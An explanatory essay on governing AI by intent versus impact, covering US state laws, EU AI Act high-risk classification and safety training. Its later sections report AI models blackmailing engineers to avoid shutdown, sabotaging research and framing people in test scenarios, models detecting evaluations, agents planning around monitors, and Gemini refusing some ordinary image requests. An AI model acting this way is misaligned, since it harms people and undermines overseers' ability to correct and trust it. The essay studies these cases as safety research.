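# Governing AI by intent or by impact, and the dispute over relying on safety training

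## What a rule can judge, and where a safety measure can sit

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Much of it is new. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press called them all "AI legislation", though they covered topics as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and AI that escapes human control.

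The first question is whether a regulator, court or company should judge what somebody meant an AI system to do, how the system behaves, what it is capable of, or what happens to people because of it. The second is where to put protective measures. Developers can act while they train a model or when they test it before release. They and their customers can control access and monitor use. Society can also strengthen workplaces, email services, courts and other settings where harm would occur.

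Someone can prefer to judge AI by its effects without rejecting safety training. Debate often makes the two positions sound the same, because it merges the question of what a rule judges with the question of where a safety measure sits. Understanding why these questions are separate requires some knowledge of how a model gets from raw data to a user.

### From training data to product

A large language model produces text by predicting what should come next, one piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence for policymakers, divides development into six overlapping stages, and different companies may handle different stages.

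Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet, and can filter out harmful material at this stage. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

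Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples they have chosen. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, often based on human preferences. Safety training applies these methods to the model's conduct. For example, developers might reward the model for declining to help build a weapon. The resulting dispositions are part of the model's weights, so copying the weights copies them too. Before release, developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, rather than testing only once at the end. The tests include standard sets of tasks and red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to provoke failures.

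A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on computers it controls and let people use the model through a chat page or a programming interface (API). The company can then monitor traffic, block accounts and replace the model. Or it can publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and retrain it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

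A model is also distinct from the products built on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Another firm can use the same model to build a quite different product with its own filters. After launch, developers gather feedback and make changes, which restarts parts of the cycle.

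### One hiring decision, judged five ways

Suppose an employer receives 500 job applications from men and 500 from women. A manager gives the CVs to a general chatbot instead of specialist hiring software and asks it to rank them against the job description. The manager then interviews 100 men and 60 women from near the top of the ranking.

Under an intent-based rule, an investigator would ask whether the developer designed or sold the chatbot for this work, and whether the employer adopted it in order to keep women out. For example, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact, meaning a result that falls more heavily on one group whatever anyone intended, does not by itself prove that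 intent. According to *Texas joins fray and enacts AI legislation*, by the employment law firm Littler, lawmakers did not want to penalise developers and users who discriminate without meaning to. A manager who only wanted to save time would probably fall outside the ban.

A behaviour-based rule requires different evidence. Without involving real applicants, a tester could give the chatbot pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and see whether the ranking changes.

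Capability is broader still, covering everything the model can do, whether or not anyone has it do so. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety framework as setting critical capability levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. An evaluator could check all of these and learn nothing about how the chatbot ranks women. A model found "safe" on capability could therefore still have the hiring problem, though this is not a defect in a framework meant for catastrophic risks.

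Impact can be expected or realised. Expected impact is a forecast. For example, the employer might estimate, before entering any CVs, which applicants the ranking would shut out. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, relied on impact assessments of this sort. Realised impact is harm that has occurred. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the same distinction, using "hazard" for the probability of future harm and "harm" for realised negative impacts.

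Illinois judges employers by the actual impact of their AI use. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB3773*, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and the clause covers recruitment and hiring. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a digest from a human-resources association, includes a law firm's reading that the outcome matters regardless of intent. The manager with no bad purpose could therefore be liable in Illinois but not under the Texas chapter on the same facts.

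But whether an effect counts as unfair depends on how it is measured. The employer interviewed 20% of the men and 12% of the women. If 250 of the men and 150 of the women met the written requirements for the job, and the employer interviewed only people who did, then 40% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women got an interview. Both calculations are correct, but only the first shows a disparity. LawAI points to research that found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. A legislature that chooses to judge effects still has to pick a measure or leave that choice to a court.

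Behaviour doesn't always match impact either. The chatbot might pass the name test but still mark down career breaks, which would hurt women more than men wherever women take more of them. It could also fail the name test without hurting anyone, because the manager never opened the ranking.

### Who could have acted, and where

The same biased ranking offers openings to quite different people.

| Place | Who can act | What they could do |
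|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer and its data suppliers | Train the model to rank matching CVs alike, or to decline to rank people |
| Testing before release | The developer and outside evaluators | Run the paired-CV test and delay release until the gap closes |
| Access and use | The developer, any firm that builds a product on the model, and the employer | Restrict bulk ranking of applicants, remove names from CVs, track interview rates by group |
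| Surroundings | Recruiters, civil rights agencies and courts | Reread a sample of rejected CVs, investigate complaints, award compensation |

Those at the top of the table can influence more uses of a model, but they know less about each one. If the developer fixes the name effect in training, every employer who uses the model benefits, including small ones that would never think to check. But the developer does not know what the job is. A model that refuses to rank people at all would also refuse to help a running coach sort athletes by their times. LawAI argues more generally that early interventions are blunter, while deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, know more about what it is doing there. Deployers can also check real results against a limit on bias. However, monitoring individual uses is hard at scale, and the work may fall to organisations that lack the means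 or the motive to do it.

Safety engineers have long considered context when deciding what makes a system safe. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could be used in a care home or a factory. In the care home, the main controls limit the force it can apply to frail residents. In the factory, the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Some writers go further and argue that safety is not a property of a model at all.

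Few developers rely on safety measures in only one place. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", the layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The disagreement is about the main locus of control, the stage or place a strategy relies on most. It is sharper for open-weight models, because the developer's controls on access disappear once the weights are downloaded. Safety then depends more on what training left in the weights and on the model's surroundings.

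### Why one answer does not settle the other

Actual rules do not consistently pair intent and behaviour with safety measures at the developer's end, and impact with measures at the user's.

Under liability for realised harm, a court judges only the outcome, but the prospect of paying damages can lead a developer to change the model's weights. LawAI notes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, compensates victims afterwards and also leads companies to prevent harm beforehand so that they don't have to pay. If rejected applicants could recover damages from the chatbot's developer, the developer would compare the likely claims with the cost of preventing them, and might well find another round of post-training cheaper. This incentive depends on whom the law covers. The Illinois clause applies to employers, so any pressure on the developer has to come from customers who complain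 or leave.

Rules about intent can bind people far removed from training. The Texas ban covers deployers as well as developers, and a defendant is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. If the employer had set out to exclude women, the ban would apply to the employer and not to the company that trained the model. The same chapter protects a defendant who discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming, which gives companies a reason to test. It allows no civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

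The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to "high-risk" systems, which are identified partly by their intended purpose, broadly the use described in materials from the provider, the party that puts the system on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among the high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer, such as an employer, may take on a provider's duties if it changes a general system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. DLA Piper notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a system can be high-risk even when a manager makes the final choice, if its output heavily influences who advances. These duties start to apply to hiring systems on 2 December 2027.

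*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many rules on harmful uses apply in practice before any harm occurs. It also argues that action at the developer can serve these rules better when abuses are too numerous to pursue one at a time. If AI agents carried out 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have 10,000 cases to investigate, while the developer of the underlying model might face no consequences.

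The case for judging impact therefore counts against safety training only if one adds that safety training fails too often, or that the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere. The Knight essay puts realised harm first and criticises the present focus on models, but it accepts that some work on models and their training data appears to help. It cites research on removing the ability to generate some child sexual abuse material through fine-tuning.

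In practice, what a rule judges still influences where a safety measure sits. Employers can count interviews by sex, but developers usually can't unless someone sends them the figures, so rules on actual effects tend to fall on deployers. And harm that has already happened can only inform the training of the next version.

### The same words in different fields

The terms "intent-based" and "impact-based" have no settled meaning. In law, "intent" refers to the intent of a person or company, but in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want, it refers to the AI's. An intent-aligned AI is trying to do what its operator wants, and an impact-aligned AI is one whose actions do not turn out badly for people. A chatbot that faithfully carried out a bigoted manager's instructions could therefore be intent-aligned while the manager broke a law about intent.

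The meaning of "impact" also varies, from forecast effects in an impact assessment to results in the Illinois clause. *Normative active inference* (2025), a paper on governing AI agents, uses the word to mean "the capacity to affect the environment without human intervention", which is closer to autonomy than to harm.

Sources also differ on what "upstream" and "downstream" mean. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for work on a model's general capabilities and the controls its developer can add, and "downstream" for safety in a particular setting. LawAI puts chip makers furthest upstream, followed by cloud providers and data suppliers, and counts model developers among the downstream actors. A proposal to "regulate upstream" would therefore apply to the model developer in McDermid and colleagues' usage, but to the developer's suppliers in LawAI's.

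## Governing AI by its stated purpose

The EU AI Act defines intent mostly through documents. Article 3(12), given in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider" in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An inspector can learn what a hiring tool is for from its manual and advertisements, without having to prove what anybody at the company privately wanted. The concept comes from EU product safety law, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025), a legal news article.

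### From purpose to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, where the product already needs a check by an outside body. The second is to have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and elections. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. High-risk systems can still be used, but they must meet requirements on accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight.

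A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that the system is meant only for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a person has already finished, for spotting patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or for doing preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that profile people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, are never exempt.

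In the Commission's examples, small differences in what a tool does change how it is classified. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The same kind of tool is high-risk if it picks the qualifications itself or also scores CVs against the description.

A system's declared purpose, foreseeable uses and actual uses may all differ. Suppose the provider of the chatbot in the hiring example sells it for the declared purpose of drafting emails and summarising reports. The provider can guess that some managers will paste in CVs anyway. If its documents rule this out, Article 3(13) would class it as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. The actual use, which is what the manager with 1,000 applications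 did, plays little part in the initial classification. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so it can be high-risk before it has any users.

Some lawyers give actual use a larger role. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the test for hiring tools as "grounded in the impact on individuals" where an employer deploys them, rather than in their stated purpose. This is only partly right. A tool's influence on decisions matters when its provider claims an exemption, but the Commission tells providers to judge that influence by the tasks they intend the system to perform, so a ranking tool would remain high-risk even if one employer ignored its rankings.

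### Why purpose is an attractive test

When a system's stated purpose determines the rules it falls under, its provider can work out its duties before it has any customers. That is hard under a rule based on results, because the same CV ranker might treat men and women evenly at one employer and unevenly at another, depending on the jobs and who applies. Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider can check its product's purpose against a closed list, which the Commission can extend only through a formal procedure. Job applicants also benefit, because the duties apply before anyone has missed out on an interview.

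The test also spares providers from answering for everyone who uses their product for a purpose they never offered. Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, as does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must normally help its successor by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

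Providers cannot escape the law simply by rewording a system's stated purpose, because their own documents can be used as evidence against them. A provider that believes its Annex III system is not high-risk must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the authorities on request. An inspector can then compare that record with the provider's sales pages. Under the Commission's draft, a provider also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a hiring tool into modules that look harmless individually, or by leaving the final choice to a manager. The Commission would assess the modules together, and would do the same for a set of AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

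Governing AI by its stated purpose works best for products with a specific use. If a company sells "CV ranking for recruiters", the product's purpose is clear to the company, its customers and the regulator, and disputes will mostly be about the exemptions.

### The trouble with general-purpose systems

A general-purpose AI system can serve a variety of purposes, directly or as part of other systems. LexisNexis writes that intended purpose "sits awkwardly" with products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which have no single aim. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy study, adds that the purpose and risk class of agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, can also be hard to discern. When a provider advertises help with "any task at work", an inspector can't find a particular purpose in its documents.

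Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A ban in the terms of service will not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote the banned use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

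Consider three ways to market the hiring chatbot, with the same model behind each.

- **As a recruitment assistant.** The provider advertises software that ranks applicants against a job description. This is high-risk, and the Commission's own examples include a tool of this kind.
- **As an assistant for everything.** The provider offers help with all office work, and a video on its website shows a manager sorting CVs. Its terms of service forbid use in hiring. Under paragraph 12 the chatbot is still high-risk, since the video promotes what the terms forbid. Without the video, the provider could still be caught unless its other materials consistently excluded hiring.
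- **As an assistant that is not for hiring.** The instructions, contracts, advertisements and technical documents all exclude the assessment of job applicants, and no example suggests otherwise. The chatbot is probably not high-risk on account of hiring, though the provider would have to deal with the other Annex III uses in the same way.

The women who applied for the job could receive identical rankings in all three cases, but the party that has to prevent a biased ranking changes.

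In the third case, the burden may fall on the employer. CEELM, a legal news site, gives a hypothetical in which Microsoft's policy forbids using Copilot to screen CVs, but someone at a company does so anyway. That could count as changing the system's purpose, which would make the company the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told the site that the provisions could be a "massive time bomb", because companies might take on this role without realising it.

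Such an employer would also get less help than other successors. The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exclusion protects the developer, but it can leave the employer responsible for a model whose documentation it has never seen. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. However, a developer that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

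This result is defensible because an employer that ignores a plain instruction has chosen the risk, and it could have bought a tool made for hiring. The defence is more convincing when management made the choice than when one hurried employee did. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how far an employee's misuse can change a system's purpose.

### Can a slogan be a purpose?

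Model providers can object to paragraph 12 on several grounds. DLA Piper, whose lawyers advise companies on the Act, argues that users determine what a multi-purpose system is for, so users should bear the resulting duties. It also reads the paragraph as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the steps needed to rebut it "may set a high bar". Many providers already mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. They would have to remove these examples, exclude those uses everywhere, or meet the high-risk requirements even though their customers mostly want help with emails.

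The claim that users set the purpose does not fit the Act very well. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. Under Article 25, a user's choice becomes decisive only when it changes that purpose. Someone who uses an "assistant for everything" to rank CVs arguably has not changed it.

A provider has a better argument from the same definition, which covers uses the provider has "specified". A general slogan arguably specifies no use. The Act also treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, whereas paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as a reason to place a use within that purpose.

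The Commission bases its position on the definition, which covers promotional materials and statements as well as instructions. Providers must describe the uses they envisage without ambiguity. On this view, a provider that leaves its product open to every context has included hiring. Otherwise it could advertise the product for any use and avoid the duties through a clause in its terms that narrows the permitted uses. The Commission says hiring deserves this care because recruitment is the main way into the labour market and employers know far more about the process than applicants do.

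The Commission's reading seems hard to dispute for the provider with the CV-sorting video, because that provider's sales materials specified hiring as a use. The reading is easier to challenge for a provider that calls its product a general assistant and says nothing about hiring. A court could accept the first application of paragraph 12 and reject the second. The Commission's guidelines would not settle the question, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

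Lawmakers have dealt with foreseeable uses more openly elsewhere in the Act. Two new bans cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot rely on its stated purpose. The law firm expects that contract terms alone would rarely be enough, because the law's recitals (its explanatory passages) also mention measures such as refusal training and output filters.

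These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, and they add a behaviour-based test to an intent-based one. Both sides of the dispute over paragraph 12 can cite them. Lawmakers evidently share the Commission's distrust of disclaimers, but they explicitly wrote foreseeability into the bans and not into the definition of intended purpose.

### Influencing an election without intending to

A purpose test can leave out some AI systems related to elections. Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's "voting behaviour", which the Commission reads broadly to include whether they vote as well as which candidate they choose. People must also be directly exposed to the system's output, which excludes tools that schedule rallies or manage campaign volunteers.

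The draft lists several systems that are covered:

- software that targets political advertisements at voters;
- a chatbot built for political actors to persuade people to support a candidate or policy;
- an AI application that questions voters about their views and recommends the closest party.

The category excludes software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver itself, and neutral chatbots that tell people where and when to vote. A tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written falls within the category, but an exemption is available.

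A general recommender system selects posts or videos for each user, and selecting some political ones is not enough for it to be covered. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), quotes the Commission as accepting that such systems "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". The Commission still excludes them because a system must be directed towards electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it".

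Imagine a party-matching application with 3,000 users and a video recommender with 30 million. The application is high-risk even if nobody follows its advice, since the Commission considers the actual result after deployment "immaterial". The recommender is not, even if researchers later find that it moved many more votes. (The Act does consider reach in its separate rules for powerful general-purpose models, along with the computing power used in training.)

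The Commission's reason is partly that other laws cover these platforms. It cites the EU's rules on political advertising and the Digital Services Act, which gives very large online platforms transparency and risk-management duties that extend to the AI systems in their services. It also regards political persuasion as legitimate, and sees the high-risk rules as a way to make the tools for it trustworthy rather than to restrict it. If every system that might affect an opinion were high-risk, the category could include news feeds and search engines generally. The recommender is therefore still regulated under other laws, but the Commission's argument is strongest for the largest platforms, and it means that the AI Act's own protections for elections do not depend on how much influence a system has.

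The Commission treats general-purpose chatbots differently from recommenders. According to the passage EPD quotes, chatbots stay outside the election category if they offer "sufficient safeguards", for example by replying that they cannot give voting advice or by providing only neutral, factual information. The Commission is therefore treating a chatbot's behaviour as evidence of its purpose, which an inspector would have to check by asking the chatbot whom to vote for and observing its response.

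EPD had earlier criticised the Act because its intent requirement made it very difficult for any AI application to count as high-risk in an election. EPD was more favourable in its analysis of 3 September 2026. It welcomed the worked examples, found the scope much broader than expected, and supported the Commission's view that classification should not depend on whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group uses the system.

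EPD still wants changes to the draft. It would include software that analyses voter data, as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did, whenever the results feed directly into attempts to influence voters. The draft excludes systems that polling and research agencies use only to inform, but EPD points out that the same analysis can be used in a targeted campaign. EPD would explicitly exclude tools that detect cyberattacks on election systems or check voter lists. It also wants a separate category for recommenders tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content.

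EPD considers chatbots its most pressing concern because it sees growing evidence that people use them in elections and that they can change opinions. It infers from the draft that a general chatbot without a safeguard against election questions could count as a voter advice tool, but finds the point "somewhat buried". EPD asks the Commission to state the rule plainly and say which safeguards are enough.

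Most of these proposals refine the purpose test without replacing it. They would cover a recommender that somebody tuned to affect electoral content, but not one that has a larger effect without being tuned for it.

### When the rules start to apply

The Commission has been slow to give the certainty that a purpose test is supposed to provide. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May and took comments until 23 July. EPD expected the final version by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published on 12 November, still cited the draft, which suggests the Commission had not adopted a final text by then.

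The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and the other uses in Annex III, including elections, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

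The new dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards will not move them automatically. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also describes a concession for high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date. These come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although special rules apply to systems for public authorities. A chatbot on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for a time, even if its provider advertises it for hiring.

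From December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The Act therefore also requires a forecast of impact, but only for systems already classed as high-risk because of their purpose.

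## The case for building safety into the model during training

The EU's purpose test determines which duties a provider has, but someone still has to make the system behave well. One way is to train the model itself to rank equivalent CVs equally, or to refuse to help build a weapon, whatever product a customer puts it in. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how they try to do this.

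### Writing down what the model should do

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its core is a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, so the model should refuse to help someone make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults that people can change. For example, the model should not abuse users by default, but it should generally roast a user who asks for it.

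OpenAI's rules are general and leave many cases unclear, so the company adds short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

OpenAI regards the good of humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. It wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them.

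*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which anyone may reuse, describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants its Claude models to be.

OpenAI argues that even a very capable model couldn't work all this out from an instruction to be "helpful and safe", because intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is easy to define, but can't decide which trade-offs to make between values. A written text also lets outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. A regulator that wanted behaviour-based rules could borrow a standard like this, although the company it regulates would have written it.

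### From a document to a disposition

Publishing a rule does nothing to a model's weights. Take a rule that a hiring chatbot should rank applicants on their qualifications alone. A developer has several ways to train it in, and usually combines them:

1. It can train the model on documents that explain the rule, or on stories about an AI that follows it.
2. It can fine-tune the model on example conversations in which the assistant ranks people properly and says why.
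3. It can have the model write several answers to the same request and reward the better ones. People can compare the answers, and the developer can then train a second model to predict their preferences and score new answers automatically. An AI can also do the comparing, with the written rules as its guide.
4. It can train the model to reason about which rules apply before it answers. OpenAI calls its version of this deliberative alignment, and says that it helps but is not a complete solution.

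AI models now produce much of the training material. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how Claude generates conversations, answers that fit the constitution, and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. The approach grew out of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic has used since 2023.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several of these methods at Anthropic. They were trying to fix a failure found in 2025, when researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's failures mostly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, while the dilemmas had the model acting through software tools. In situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model seemed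 to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The team then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often, on average, each copy misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

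| Added training examples | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, but the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

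Training the model on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though every example closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that conduct helped far more. The advice examples looked quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Claude made these examples by drafting a hard question, revising it, answering it, and then rewriting the answer using the relevant part of the constitution as a guide. Without that last rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

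In a separate experiment, training on a large set of texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because a developer might otherwise undo its own safety work while training the model to be more useful.

Anthropic tested its own models in invented scenarios, so the percentages don't measure how often a Claude model would misbehave when doing real work. Training a model on scenarios close to a test can also hide a problem without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A later section covers how well safety training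 withstands attacks and retraining.

### Trying to do right and doing right

If training succeeds in making a model intent-aligned, the model tries to do what its operator wants. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the researcher Paul Christiano for this idea, which concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if she believed he wanted apples. The definition is loose, since nobody has settled what it means for an AI to "try" or how to establish what a person "wants".

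Impact alignment depends on how the AI's actions turn out, whatever its motives. A more technical account connects the two. It starts from an agent's behavioural objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from watching it act. The agent is intent-aligned if perfect pursuit of that goal would be impact-aligned. It has capability robustness if it pursues the goal well even in situations unlike those it met in training. The claim is then:

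intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The hiring chatbot shows why the first condition isn't enough. Suppose it tries to find the best-qualified applicants, as the manager asked, but it has seen few CVs with career breaks and mistakes a two-year gap for a lack of skill. It ranks 40 qualified women below less qualified men, and the women miss their interviews. The chatbot's goal is fine, but it isn't good enough at the job. Teaching it to read CVs properly would help, while teaching it to care more about fairness might change nothing.

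A system can be harmless without having good intentions. A calculator is harmless but has no intentions, and a badly motivated system may be too weak to hurt anyone.

One can also object that "pursues the goal well" has no fixed standard. A researcher who is highly capable by most measures might sincerely try to build a safe AI and build a dangerous one by mistake. The implication holds only if that mistake counts as a failure of capability, but then capability robustness has to cover every serious error a well-meaning agent could make, which is a lot to require.

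Another way to judge an AI's impact, without considering motives, is by what people can still achieve once it is running. The AI is "non-obstructive" over a set of possible goals if, for every goal in the set, people can expect to achieve it at least as well with the AI on as with it off. The range of goals matters because people don't know exactly what they will want later. An AI that forced one good outcome on everyone would fail the test for anybody who preferred another.

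Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, so non-obstruction is more useful for thinking than for regulating. But it gives developers a reason to train for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. If a developer gets a corrigible AI's goals slightly wrong, people can still change course. Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the meantime, since an AI that hurt one random person each day but never resisted being switched off would still be corrigible.

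### Why act this early

The simplest argument for safety training is that one fix by the developer helps everyone who uses the model, as it helped every employer in the hiring example. But mistakes spread in the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how Google tried in 2024 to make the images Gemini generated more diverse. Its adjustments led Gemini to depict German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and to refuse requests for a white couple while accepting requests for couples of other races.

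A second argument is that a trained disposition may apply in cases nobody wrote a rule for. An engineer who builds a filter has to anticipate what it should catch. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong might also refrain from abuses its developer never thought of, and the advice experiment is evidence that training can carry over in this way. OpenAI is more cautious, pointing out that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then misbehave in a new situation.

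The third argument is that safeguards may fail against a capable system that works against them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A monitor that reads an agent's messages may catch a clumsy agent, but an agent that knows about the monitor could plan around it, and might succeed if it were more capable than the people who built the monitor. An agent with no inclination to evade the monitor would be much safer.

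This is a good reason to work on training, but it doesn't justify neglecting outside defences, which are all that remain if training has failed and nobody has noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to judge the actions of very capable systems unaided, and will need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones. Somebody would have to train those monitors to be trustworthy, so the outside defences would also depend on training.

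OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone either. It regards model behaviour as only one part of safety, alongside other layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement. It also accepts that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, which is one reason it writes specific rules into the Spec. Critics of training-time safety give that lack of context much more weight (see the later section).

### Agents that obey the law

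Greater competence cannot make an intent-aligned system safe when its operator wants something harmful. If a manager tells a loyal and capable agent to keep women off the shortlist and leave no evidence, the agent will do it well. O'Keefe and colleagues call such a system an "AI henchman". It weighs the penalties for breaking the law against the benefits, so it would avoid offences that are easy to detect and trace back to its principal (the person it works for), and commit others when the benefits were greater.

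O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, meaning agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. They think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier writers imagined, because current models can read and reason about statutes with some reliability. Future agents could look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Developers would therefore try to instil a general disposition to obey the law rather than a fixed list of commands.

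A developer could train agents to follow ethical values, but it would have to choose which ones. The Gemini episode led to complaints that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democracy the law has a better claim to bind everyone's agents, because elected representatives made it. It also has recognised sources, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. They don't say that obeying the law is enough, since many immoral acts are legal.

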